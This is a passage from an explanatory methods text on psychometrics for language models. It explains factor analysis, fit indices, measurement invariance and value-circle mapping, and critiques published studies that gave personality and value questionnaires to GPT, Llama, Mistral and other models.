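| Rarely speaks up in meetings | Extraversion | Reverse | 0.77 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Plans ahead | Conscientiousness | Forward | 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 |
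| Is disorganised at work | Conscientiousness | Reverse | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |

When the items pair by trait, the factors are extraversion and conscientiousness. When they pair by keying, one factor contains the forward-keyed items and the other the reverse-keyed ones, and neither is a trait. A researcher who expected two traits and only counted the factors would report success in both cases. To identify the factors, the researcher has to compare the loadings with the wording and keying of each item. In this example, the scale scores would also indicate the problem, because Cronbach's alpha for each trait is 0.75 when the items pair by trait but 0 when they pair by keying, and the correlation between the extraversion and conscientiousness scores rises from 0 to 0.6.

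With more items, the researcher usually ignores loadings below some cut-off, often 0.3 or 0.4, and looks at what the remaining items on each factor have in common. This takes some judgement, and a researcher can invent a name for almost any handful of items, so comparing the loadings with people's loadings on the same items is more informative than a plausible name.

### Three GPT models and two personality questionnaires

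Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2025) used the same exploratory procedure on people and language models. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2024 and then in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. They recruited a representative UK sample of 401 people and kept 365 after removing those who failed an attention check or finished in under six minutes. They also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo 401 times each, without personas and at mixed temperatures, and got 399, 387 and 401 usable runs respectively.

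People and models answered the HEXACO-60 and the Dark Side of Humanity Scale. The Dark Side scale has 42 items, such as "I enjoy seeing people hurt", with six options from "not at all like me" to "very much like me". Its four subscales measure successful psychopathy, grandiose entitlement, sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage. The questionnaire came out in December 2021, three months after the training data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ended, so the models are unlikely to have learned its structure from the published version.

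Peereboom and colleagues left GPT-4 Turbo out of the analysis because of its constant answers on both questionnaires. For the other two models, they first tried to confirm the six HEXACO dimensions, but this failed for both. For GPT-3.5, the software estimated correlations above 1 between factors, which are impossible, and for GPT-4 it did not reach a solution. Neither model therefore has a fit value to compare with the human one.

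They then explored the HEXACO answers with principal axis factoring and an oblique rotation. To choose the number of factors, they looked for a bend in a scree plot, which shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and counted the eigenvalues above 1. They got seven factors for both people and GPT-4, and five for GPT-3.5. The people's items mostly grouped by trait, but in both GPT models the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits, much like the second pairing in the four-item example (a later section discusses why). GPT-4's structure was therefore very different from people's, even though it had the same number of factors. One of its factors contained only honesty-humility items and another only emotionality items, but each had very few items.

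Using a random temperature for each run could have caused this result by itself, since a run at high temperature departs from the model's usual answers on many items at once. But Peereboom and colleagues also collected extra runs at fixed temperatures, and those did not produce a sensible structure either. This check is the best part of the study because it rules out the most obvious design flaw as the explanation.

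### The dark-trait answers

The answers to the Dark Side of Humanity Scale were unfit for factoring. In both models they passed Bartlett's test but fell short of 0.6 on KMO, and Peereboom and colleagues concluded that no underlying factor was present. The published means and standard deviations point to something else, at least for GPT-3.5:

| Scale | People: mean (SD) | GPT-3.5: mean (SD) | People: correlation with honesty-humility | GPT-3.5: correlation with honesty-humility |
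|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful psychopathy | 1.92 (0.81) | 1.68 (1.66) | −0.57 | 0.41 |
| Grandiose entitlement | 1.70 (0.82) | 1.69 (1.67) | −0.50 | 0.41 |
| Sadistic cruelty | 1.15 (0.36) | 1.68 (1.66) | −0.33 | 0.40 |
| Entitlement rage | 1.68 (0.79) | 1.70 (1.67) | −0.37 | 0.41 |

On a scale from 1 to 6, scores with a mean of 1.68 can't have a standard deviation larger than

$$\sqrt{(1.68 - 1)(6 - 1.68)} \approx 1.71$$

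and they reach that maximum only if every run scores exactly 1 or exactly 6. GPT-3.5's 1.66 is very close. About one run in seven must have scored near 6, and the rest near 1. The four scales also have almost the same mean, the same spread and the same correlation with honesty-humility, so it was probably the same runs each time, with an answer of "very much like me" to nearly everything.

If so, the items correlated almost perfectly, and there was one overwhelming dimension instead of none. KMO can fail here too. When some items are near copies of each other, the calculation of partial correlations becomes unstable, and two copies stay strongly correlated even after the researcher removes what they share with the other items. The data also failed a separate check for items that the other items predict almost perfectly, which fits this explanation. Such a dimension would separate the runs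 that agreed with everything from the runs that agreed with nothing, so it would still not be a dark personality.

GPT-3.5 averaged 1.68 on sadistic cruelty, significantly higher than the human average of 1.15. Peereboom and colleagues note that with only the scale scores and no factor analysis, their main finding would have been that GPT-3.5 might be unsafe. But hardly any runs scored near the model's average. In most runs, GPT-3.5 denied every sadistic statement, more firmly than people did, and in roughly 55 of the 399 it endorsed nearly all of them.

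The paper also describes GPT-3.5 as significantly higher than people on entitlement rage, with means of 1.70 and 1.68. This is probably a misreading of the statistical test, which compared the groups by rank. If six in seven of GPT-3.5's runs are near the bottom of the scale, most of its runs rank below most people, and the significant difference is likely to be that GPT-3.5 scored lower.

GPT-3.5's positive correlations with honesty-humility imply that runs that claimed every dark trait also scored about 0.4 points higher on the five-point honesty-humility scale. This may be because some runs confused the two ends of the six-point scale, but the published summary doesn't show whether they did.

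GPT-4's correlations were negative, as expected, ranging from −0.24 to −0.22. Peereboom and colleagues warn that someone working only with scale scores might have accepted this as evidence that the questionnaires are valid for GPT-4. The evidence is even weaker than they suggest. GPT-4's mean on sadistic cruelty was 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.18, so nearly all the variation must have come from a handful of the 387 runs. The correlation therefore depends on how those few runs answered the honesty items.

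### How far the study reaches

The variation in this study came from temperature, random sampling and, because each run presented the items in a single prompt, the influence of earlier answers on later ones. The factors are good evidence that scale scores from repeated runs of these models do not measure the HEXACO traits. Peereboom and colleagues also suggest that the traits may not exist in language models at all, but their data can't support this, because a model with perfectly stable traits would give nearly constant answers and leave only noise to analyse.

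The human comparison also has weaknesses. The human data had a mediocre comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.75, so a poor fit in the models would not have been remarkable in itself. The seventh human factor may come partly from the rule of keeping factors with eigenvalues above 1, which tends to keep too many. Parallel analysis would have been a better choice for all the samples. Still, the items grouped by content in the human data but not in the models' data, and a different number of factors seems unlikely to reverse that.

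All three models are OpenAI models from 2023 and early 2024. Developers have since replaced them several times, so the specific loadings are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful, and so is the warning about averages, which applies to any model whose runs fall into two clusters.

### Humour styles in six open models

*Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (Münker, EMNLP 2025) tested newer models from other developers on a different questionnaire, the Humor Styles Questionnaire. It has 32 items, eight for each of four ways of using humour: affiliative (to get on with others), self-enhancing (to cope with stress), aggressive (to put others down) and self-defeating (at one's own expense). Its structure is fairly clear in people. *Clusterpath Gaussian Graphical Modeling* (2024) applies another clustering method to human answers and finds four groups that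 largely match the intended styles.

Münker gave the items to a small and a large version of each of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, with between 7 and 123 billion parameters. He collected 1,000 runs per model at default settings, without personas. Each item had its own prompt, which also contained the previous five items and the model's answers to them, except in a second version without this history. For comparison he used answers from 1,071 people, a table of random answers, and a table that kept the human mean and spread of each item but scrambled the correlations.

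Münker compared two sets of respondents by calculating the 496 correlations among the 32 items in each set, then the cosine similarity between the two lists of correlations, which is 1 when they have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. Ten samples of 100 people averaged 0.82 in similarity to each other. With the history in the prompt, the six models averaged 0.049 in similarity to people, and the highest was the small Qwen model at 0.164. (Münker's text also gives the average as 0.026, but his table of individual values supports 0.049.) Without the history, no model scored above 0.011.

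Münker looked for groups of items with exploratory graph analysis, which Golino and Epskamp (2017) proposed for estimating the number of dimensions. The method treats items as points in a network and uses the partial correlation between two items as the strength of their link. A statistical penalty sets weak links to exactly zero to filter out chance correlations. A second algorithm then looks for communities, which are groups of items with strong links to each other and weak links to other items. It merges items from which a random walk along the links would tend to reach the same places. The number of communities is the estimated number of dimensions.

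The method needs no rotation and assigns each item to a community automatically. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for developing questionnaires, points out that it also doesn't assume that an unobserved trait causes the correlations. In the simulations by Cosemans and colleagues, it found the right number of dimensions in 96 to 99% of samples with strong items and in 30 to 67% of samples with weak ones. Parallel analysis nearly always failed with the weak items. But the method would find two communities in both versions of the four-item example, so the researcher still has to check which items are in each community.

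Münker's human data produced the four humour styles. With the history in the prompt, the models' answers formed these communities:

| Model | Communities | Range of Cronbach's alpha over the four styles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 0.79 to 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 0.46 to 0.62 |
| Mistral 123B | 6 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | 0.30 to 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 0.08 to 0.14 |

Both Llama models are missing because they gave some items the same answer in every run. Without the history, Mistral 7B produced four communities, the same number as in the human data, but they mixed items from different humour styles.

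Münker's design can't support his conclusion that language models organise psychological concepts in a fundamentally different way from people. In the version without history, every run received the same 32 separate prompts, so any two items could correlate only by chance. The alphas in that version ran from 0.01 to 0.21, about the same as the 0.07 to 0.13 for purely random answers. Similarities between unrelated lists of 496 numbers will mostly fall between −0.09 and 0.09, and all six models' similarities to people fell in that range. Any model would have got this result, even one with a perfectly human understanding of humour, and the four communities from Mistral 7B were a product of noise.

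The version with history is only slightly more informative. The items rotate through the four styles, so the previous item of the same style is always four places back. Each prompt contained five earlier items, so only one of them shared the current item's style. Of the 112 pairs of items that share a style, only 28 ever appeared in the same prompt. The other 84 could correlate only indirectly, through the answers in between. People answer all 32 items with the same sense of humour, but nothing comparable connected the distant items in a model's run. Peereboom and colleagues' single prompt was a better test in this respect.

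The two smaller models reached moderate alphas with the history, so their earlier answers clearly affected later ones. Münker calls a model's pattern of correlations its fingerprint, but he compared samples only within the human data. Splitting each model's 1,000 runs in half and comparing the halves would show whether the pattern is reproducible. A low similarity to people would indicate a real difference in structure only if the halves agreed as the human samples do, because otherwise the model would have no structure to compare.

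## Testing whether the human model fits

Exploratory factor analysis returns a grouping of items for almost any table of answers, and the researcher then has to judge how closely it resembles the human one. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher fixes the human grouping in advance and measures how well it reproduces the correlations between items. Each item may load only on its intended trait, and the software looks for the loadings that best fit those correlations. If even the best loadings leave large errors, the human grouping probably does not describe these respondents.

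### Implied and observed correlations

Two extraversion items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Items from different traits can correlate only to the extent that the traits do. If extraversion and conscientiousness correlate at 0.2, an extraversion item with a loading of 0.8 and a conscientiousness item with a loading of 0.6 should correlate at 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.10.

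Suppose a language model's answers instead give a correlation of 0.50 between the two extraversion items, which is off by only 0.06, and 0.45 between the items from different traits, which is off by 0.35. The software could remove the larger error by raising the correlation between the traits to 0.94. The fitted model would then predict that every extraversion item correlates with the conscientiousness items almost as strongly as with the other extraversion items, and the other correlations in the table may not fit that prediction.

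The 60 items of the BFI-2 have 1,770 correlations between them. The five-trait model has to reproduce these from 70 parameters, which are 60 loadings and ten correlations between traits. This leaves 1,700 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of ways the data can fail to fit the model.

### Two measures of misfit

The software combines all the errors into a chi-square statistic. If the model is exactly right and the sample is large, chi-square should be about equal to the degrees of freedom, so any excess measures the misfit. But the excess also grows with the number of respondents, and even trivial errors become statistically significant in a large sample, so researchers rescale the excess.

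The comparative fit index, or CFI, compares the excess with that of a baseline model in which no items correlate at all (marked 0 below). The root mean square error of approximation, or RMSEA, spreads the excess over the degrees of freedom and the respondents:

$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2 - df}{\chi^2_0 - df_0} \qquad \text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2 - df}{df\,(N-1)}}$$

Suppose that 101 respondents answer 16 items. The model has a chi-square of 300 on 100 degrees of freedom, and the baseline has 900 on 120. Then

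$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{200}{780} \approx 0.74 \qquad \text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{200}{100 \times 100}} \approx 0.14$$

The model removes about three quarters of the baseline's misfit. It meets neither of the usual cutoffs, a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA of at most 0.06.

The two indices can also disagree. Suppose the items are so noisy that they hardly correlate, and the chi-squares are 130 for the model and 200 for the baseline. The RMSEA is now 0.055, which passes, but the CFI is only 0.63. Methodologists use the term "reliability paradox" for this problem, in which poor items can get a good RMSEA because their correlations are so weak that even a wrong model is not far off.

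### Models without a usable solution

Sometimes the software fails to find a best set of loadings, which is called non-convergence. Other times it finds an improper solution, which contains impossible values such as a correlation above 1 or a negative error variance.

The estimated correlation between two traits can exceed 1 when items correlate more strongly across the traits than within them. For example, if all loadings are 0.5, items within a trait correlate at 0.25. If items from two different traits correlate at 0.35, the correlation between the traits would have to be 0.35 / 0.25 = 1.4. Such a result suggests that the items are grouped wrongly. Peereboom and colleagues' model for GPT-3.5 failed, with correlations above 1 between traits.

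Estimation can also fail because there are too few respondents or because some items hardly vary. In the simulations in *Methods for analytical validation of novel digital clinical measures*, it failed in 10.1% of samples of 35, in 0.5% of samples of 100 and in no samples of 1,000. When estimation fails, the model has no fit value, which is different from having a bad one, and the researcher still has to find out why it failed.

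### How far to trust the cutoffs

Methodologists usually derive cutoffs from simulations, as *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* explains. They generate data from a known model, fit correct and incorrect models to the data, and look for a value of the fit index that separates the two. Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, argue against fixed cutoffs because a cutoff is valid only for data similar to those in the simulation that produced it.

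The cutoffs have also changed over time. *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument (KDQOL-SF)* cites an older recommendation of 0.90 for the CFI, and a scheme that classes an RMSEA between 0.05 and 0.08 as reasonable and one above 0.10 as unacceptable.

Models of longer questionnaires tend to fit worse. *Bifactor exploratory structural equation modeling*, a meta-analysis of factor models, found that one-factor models with more items had clearly lower CFIs. Whether a model passes also depends on the fit index. In the clinical simulations with 100 respondents, 84% of the models passed on CFI, but only 31% passed on RMSEA.

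Language models' answers may be even further from the conditions behind the usual cutoffs, because models often leave some answer options almost unused. *Calibrating fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA* (Liu, Liu and Okech, 2026) develops separate cutoffs for such sparse ratings. A researcher can also make a cutoff for a particular study by simulating answers from the human loadings, with as many rows as the study has, and computing the correct model's CFI on the simulated answers.

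### Levels of measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the condition that a questionnaire relates to the trait in the same way in two populations. In William Meredith's definition from 1993, two respondents with the same level of the trait must have the same probabilities of giving each answer, whichever population they belong to. To test this, researchers add an intercept $\tau$ (tau) to the factor equation, which is the expected answer of a respondent at zero on the factor:

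$$x_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i\,\eta + \varepsilon_i$$

They then fit the model to both populations at once and, at each level below, require more of it to be the same in both. Each level includes the requirements of the levels above it.

| Level | What must be equal | What the researcher can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factor | The grouping of the items, but no scores |
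| Metric | The loadings | How strongly the traits relate to each other and to other variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average levels of the traits |
| Strict | The error variances | The spread and reliability of the scale scores |

Most claims about the personality of language models compare averages, for instance that a model is more agreeable than people, so they need scalar invariance, which means equal loadings and intercepts. Suppose that people's answers to "is outgoing, sociable" follow $3.0 + 0.8\eta$ and a model's follow $3.5 + 0.8\eta$, where $\eta$ is extraversion. The loadings are equal but the intercepts differ, so a model as extraverted as the average person would score half a point higher on the item.

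*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) illustrates the whole procedure, although it compares men and women simulated by a language model rather than models and people. The CFI was 0.954 at the configural level and 0.953 with equal loadings, but it fell to 0.932 with equal intercepts. Researchers often treat a drop of more than 0.01 as a failure. By that rule, the simulated men and women have the same loadings, but their average scores are not comparable.

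The comparison between people and language models usually ends before the configural level because the factor model doesn't fit one of the populations. Requiring equal loadings then makes little sense, since adding constraints can't improve the fit. Sühr and colleagues ran no test on both populations together for this reason. But people's answers also miss the usual cutoffs in most of these studies, so the human data would rule out the test by the same reasoning. A researcher who wants to run the full test first needs a factor model that fits people, such as the BFI-2 model that includes facets and a tendency to agree.

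A shortcut is to compare the model's loadings directly with people's. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) do this in *Position* for the BFI-2 item about being inventive. Its loading on open-mindedness is 0.60 in people, and they estimated it at 0.25 in GPT-4 from 100 runs without personas, after dropping 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. They conclude that open-mindedness explains about 36% of the variance in people's answers to the item and 6% in GPT-4's.

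These are standardised loadings, though, and they depend on how much the respondents differ on the trait. Suppose that the measurement model is identical in both populations, with an unstandardised loading of 0.6 and an error variance of 0.64. In people, the trait has a variance of 1. If its variance across GPT-4's runs is only 0.12, the standardised loading falls to

$$\frac{0.6\sqrt{0.12}}{\sqrt{0.6^2 \times 0.12 + 0.64}} \approx 0.25$$

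Repeated runs of one model probably differ much less than people do, so a loading of 0.25 is compatible with perfect metric invariance. The 18 constant items are also evidence that the runs differ little.

### The BFI-2 in three language models

Sühr and colleagues ran the best-known confirmatory test of a personality questionnaire on language models. They published it as a preprint in 2023, revised it in 2024 and presented it at an ACM conference in November 2025. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Developers have since replaced all three models, but in *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn (2026) still criticizes the use of human personality tests on language models.

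Sühr and colleagues had each model complete 100 BFI-2 questionnaires in each of three conditions. In two of them, every questionnaire had its own persona, such as a vegan who practises yoga daily and works in marketing. One of these two conditions presented the items in separate contexts, and the other presented them in a shared context. The third condition used no personas and fixed the first answer instead.

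The first analysis was a principal components analysis, fixed at five components, with an orthogonal rotation. No language model, in any condition, showed the five blocks of items found in people. GPT-4's forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separated to some extent when it was given personas, and less so without them. Llama 2's items formed two components when the first answer was fixed.

Sühr and colleagues then fitted several confirmatory models. The single-trait model puts the 12 items of one trait on one factor, and the researchers averaged its fit over the five traits. The facet model splits those 12 items over three factors, and the five-factor model covers all 60 items at once. The table shows the results with personas. Results for the shared context are before the slash, and those for separate contexts are after it.

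| Respondents | Alpha | Single-trait CFI | Facet CFI | Five-factor CFI | Five-factor RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 / 0.85 | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.32 / 0.29 | 0.39 / 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.51 | 0.39 / 0.39 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.10 / 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.12 / 0.12 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

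With the first answer fixed, the five-factor model had a CFI of 0.35 for GPT-3.5 and 0.33 for GPT-4, and gave no solution for Llama 2. The BFI-2 model with facets and an extra factor for agreement fits people's answers well but gave no solution for any language model.

The five-factor CFIs of 0.24 to 0.58 are well below the human 0.71, but they aren't directly comparable because the human figure comes from the 50-item IPIP questionnaire, which has different and fewer items than the BFI-2.

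The single-trait models are a fairer comparison, because their human figure does come from the BFI-2. In the shared context, the fit for GPT-4 was almost exactly the same as for people, with a CFI of 0.78 against 0.79 and an RMSEA of 0.13 for both. Under personas, GPT-4's answers to the 12 items of one trait were about as consistent with each other as people's. The problem must lie mostly in how the items of different traits relate to each other, which a single-trait model can't detect.

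The facet results are probably misleading. Splitting a trait's 12 items into three facets improved the fit for people but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.55 for GPT-4. However, Sühr and colleagues forced the facets to be uncorrelated. If the facets are allowed to correlate, splitting a trait can't worsen chi-square, because the single-trait model is the special case in which the facets correlate perfectly. GPT-4's fit must therefore have fallen because its facets were strongly correlated, as one would expect of facets of the same trait. The human figure comes from Soto and John, who probably let the facets correlate.

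One hundred rows are also few for 60 items. With so few, chi-square comes out about a third too high even when the model is exactly right. Suppose that five uncorrelated traits lie behind the answers and that every loading is 0.7, which would give an alpha of 0.92, the same as GPT-4's. By a rough calculation, the correct model would get a CFI of only about 0.83 and an RMSEA of about 0.06 with 100 rows.

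GPT-4's CFI of 0.58 and RMSEA of 0.12 are much worse than that, so the lack of rows explains only part of its poor fit. For GPT-3.5 it may explain most of the low CFI. An alpha of 0.72 corresponds to loadings of about 0.42, and with loadings that weak even the correct model would get a CFI of about 0.49, compared with GPT-3.5's 0.36. GPT-3.5's RMSEA of 0.10 is still too high. A CFI of 0.95 could not have been reached with this design. The figure for people was probably not lowered in the same way, since Sühr and colleagues had more than a million human answers to the IPIP questionnaire.

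The experiment is still good evidence that these three models, imitating these personas, did not produce the human structure. Both the loadings and the fit indices support this conclusion, and Llama 2's RMSEA of 0.39 is far too high for a small sample to explain. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much the models' results differed from people's.

### Why alpha was high

Cronbach's alpha depends on the number of items in a scale, $k$, and their average correlation, $\bar r$. When the items have equal variances,

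$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.3 have a Cronbach's alpha of 3.6 / 4.3, or 0.84. Two items with the same correlation have an alpha of only 0.46. Researchers usually want at least 0.70, which a 12-item scale reaches with an average correlation of just 0.16.

The formula for alpha does not include correlations with items from other scales. If all 60 items of the BFI-2 correlated at 0.3 with each other, all five scales would have an alpha of 0.84, even though the answers would have only one dimension.

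Alpha can also be high when the items within a scale don't belong together. Suppose 12 items form two groups of six, with correlations of 0.7 inside each group and 0 between the groups. The average correlation is 0.32 and alpha is 0.85, yet a single factor would fit badly. Something like this may have happened with Llama 2. Its alpha of 0.94 implies an average correlation of about 0.57, but its single-trait CFI was only 0.49, so the correlations must have been strong but very uneven.

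Sühr and colleagues also calculated McDonald's hierarchical omega, which estimates how much of the variance in a scale score comes from the general factor. Llama 2 scored 0.96. But omega is calculated from the loadings of a factor model, which mean little if the model doesn't fit.

An alpha above the human value can be a warning sign. *Plausible but Not Valid*, which compares 37 models with Lithuanian employees on work questionnaires, cautions that overly coherent answers make reliability look better than the human data would justify.

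### Self-descriptions and demographic profiles

Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, tested whether the kind of persona matters. They used the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are also long out of date. One set of respondents had 150 personas, each with four or five random sentences of self-description. The other had 1,000 profiles of real people from a BBC survey, which listed mostly demographic facts such as age, income, education and number of children.

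Every persona answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 60 other items on mood, aggression and creativity. The model received each item in a separate call at temperature 0, for 239,200 calls in total. For comparison, Petrov and colleagues used 123,828 complete human records from the BBC survey, which included the same Big Five questionnaire.

With the self-descriptions, alpha reached 0.70 on all 13 subscales for GPT-4 and on 11 for GPT-3.5. With the demographic profiles, it did so on only four and three subscales. The confirmatory analysis of the Big Five items gave these results:

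| Respondents | Rows | GFI | IFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 123,828 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5, self-descriptions | 150 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, self-descriptions | 150 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5, demographic profiles | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, demographic profiles | 1,000 | no solution | no solution | no solution |

The incremental fit index (IFI) is closely related to the CFI. The goodness-of-fit index (GFI) is roughly the share of the observed variances and covariances that the model reproduces. The GFI is a poor guide here because it depends heavily on the number of rows. Even an exactly correct model of 44 items would have a GFI of only about 0.79 with 150 rows, compared with 0.96 with 1,000.

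GPT-3.5 with demographic profiles is a case of the reliability paradox. Its GFI and RMSEA are practically the same as people's, but most of its loadings are below 0.50. Its IFI and RMSEA imply that a model in which no items correlate would have an RMSEA of about 0.09 on these data. That is below the 0.10 at which an RMSEA counts as unacceptable, so an RMSEA of 0.06 is very weak evidence that the Big Five model fits. The IFI of 0.57 is more informative, and Petrov and colleagues also trust it more.

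GPT-4 with self-descriptions came closest to people, reproducing part of the human structure. Its loadings were similar to human ones on four traits, but all except one of its neuroticism loadings were below 0.40. The traits also correlated with each other much more strongly than in people. GPT-4's IFI of 0.64 is not very far below the human 0.75, and here both figures come from the same questionnaire. The small number of rows matters less than in the BFI-2 experiment, because by the same rough calculation a correct model with loadings of 0.6 would still have an IFI above 0.9.

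The estimation failed for GPT-4 with demographic profiles, which Petrov and colleagues attribute to very high correlations between the traits. Income and number of children reveal little about personality, so such profiles give a model little basis for varying its answers on one trait independently of another. The failure may therefore be due more to the profiles than to GPT-4, as Petrov and colleagues partly acknowledge.

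Fit was often better on the other questionnaires, which have 11 to 29 items and fewer factors. The IFI was between 0.81 and 0.93 in every reported case except the creativity scale for GPT-4 with demographic profiles, where it was 0.58. The study reports no human fit values for these questionnaires, so it is hard to know whether the language models did well or the questionnaires were easier to fit.

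How the answers were read may have affected both experiments. Petrov and colleagues let the models write freely and took the first digit in the text. They noticed that replies starting with a digit overwhelmingly started with a 3, the neutral answer. Sühr and colleagues accepted only a single token from the GPT models, so their data may contain too many neutral answers, which would weaken the correlations. Taking the first digit can also cause errors, because a reply such as "on a scale from 1 to 5, I would choose 4" counts as a 1. Running the same personas through both methods would show how much of the poor fit comes from misreading the answers.

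## Checking value questionnaires for the circle of values

A confirmatory model that puts each item on one factor would fit a value questionnaire badly even if a language model answered exactly as people do, because Schwartz's values form a circle instead of separate blocks. The order around the circle is self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, tradition, conformity, benevolence and universalism, which is next to self-direction. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement (achievement and power) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism).

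In an idealised version, value $i$ sits at the angle $\theta_i$, and two values correlate at the cosine of the angle between them:

$$r_{ij} = \cos(\theta_i - \theta_j) = \cos\theta_i\cos\theta_j + \sin\theta_i\sin\theta_j$$

Two uncorrelated factors would produce the right-hand side if each value had loadings of $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Two factors therefore reproduce the correlations exactly, but the loadings have no simple structure. A value at 45° loads 0.71 on both factors, and rotating the factors only makes other values load on both instead. The theory is about the order of the values around the circle, which is hard to see in a table of loadings, so researchers draw a map instead.

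### From answers to a map

Rozen and colleagues calculate the 171 correlations between the 19 value scores, then use multidimensional scaling to map the values. The software converts each correlation into a distance, for example $1 - r$, and places the 19 values as points on a plane so that the distances between them match the calculated distances as closely as possible.

Suppose that each of the four broad groups of values correlates −0.17 with its neighbours and −0.66 with its opposite. The distances are then 1.17 and 1.66, which are the side and the diagonal of a square, so the four points fit on the plane exactly. With 19 values, some error always remains. The software produces a map even when the correlations are pure noise, and the points tend to spread over a roughly round area. A round map is therefore evidence for the theory only if the values are in the right order.

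Correlations don't determine which value goes at the top of the map. Procrustes alignment therefore centres the model's map on the human map, then rotates or flips it until the two positions of each value are as close as possible. The misfit is the sum of the squared distances that remain. Standard software also scales both maps to the same size, so that the misfit runs from 0 for identical maps to 1. Rozen and colleagues don't mention scaling, but all their results fall in this range.

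Aligning two maps produces some agreement even when they are unrelated. By a rough calculation, maps of 19 values with randomly shuffled labels would have an average misfit of 0.92, and about one in twenty would have a misfit below 0.80.

### What centring changes

Centring, the subtraction of each respondent's own mean, corrects for respondents who give high ratings to every value, but it also changes the correlations. Suppose that the 19 scores are unrelated and each has a variance of $\sigma^2$. Every centred score contains the same subtracted mean, so for any two values

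$$\text{Cov} = -\frac{\sigma^2}{19} \qquad \text{Var} = \frac{18\,\sigma^2}{19} \qquad r = -\frac{1}{18} \approx -0.06$$

Centring makes the values correlate slightly negatively even when they do not conflict. With ten values, the correlation would be −0.11. A small negative correlation between centred values is therefore not evidence of a conflict.

Each respondent's 19 centred scores add up to zero, so any one of them can be calculated from the other 18. This makes the covariance matrix singular, so its determinant is zero and it has no inverse. Maximum-likelihood factor analysis and the partial correlations in KMO both require the inverse, and Bartlett's test requires the logarithm of the determinant, so none will work. The researcher can leave one value out, or keep the raw scores and add a factor for agreement. Multidimensional scaling is unaffected because it doesn't require the inverse.

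If each group in the four-group example has a variance of 1, a general tendency to agree with a variance of 2 adds 2 to every variance and covariance. The correlation between neighbours rises from −0.17 to $(2 - 0.17)/3 = 0.61$, and the correlation between opposites rises from −0.66 to $(2 - 0.66)/3 = 0.45$. All the correlations are now positive, so the table no longer shows the opposition. Centring removes the tendency's contribution and restores the original correlations.

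Leaving out centring affects the map less than the table. The uncentred correlations give distances of 0.39 and 0.55, which form the same square at a third of the size. Agreement that affects all values equally doesn't change the shape of the map, as long as the values have similar variances. It may therefore not matter much that Rozen and colleagues describe centring for their ranking of values but not for their correlations.

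Centring can't remove a tendency to agree that is stronger for some values than for others. If this tendency raises the benevolence scores a lot and the power scores a little, subtracting the mean leaves benevolence too high and power too low, which looks like a conflict between the two values.

### Six models and five kinds of prompt

Rozen and colleagues tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2, all of which developers have since replaced. They ran each model 300 times per prompt at each temperature, half the time with the questionnaire's "he" wording and half with "she". The plain prompt contained only the usual instructions. The other four prompts told the model whom to answer as:

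- **Value:** a person described by a phrase for one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". The phrases come from a different value questionnaire. Rozen and colleagues call this prompt the Value Anchor.
- **Demographic:** a person with a randomly chosen age, gender, occupation and hobby.
- **Persona:** a character that the model had previously invented in two or three sentences.
- **Name:** a title and surname, with 60 combinations from each of five ethnic groups.

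The models mostly ranked the values much as people do. The rank correlation with the human order was above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt, although it was very low for GPT-4 with the plain prompt. Some differences were consistent. For example, with the value prompt at temperature 0, four of the six models ranked tolerance first, while people ranked it sixth.

The maps varied much more than the rankings. The table gives the misfit to the human map at temperature 0 and then at 0.7.

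| Model | Plain | Value | Demographic | Persona | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.32 / 0.28 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.45 / 0.44 |
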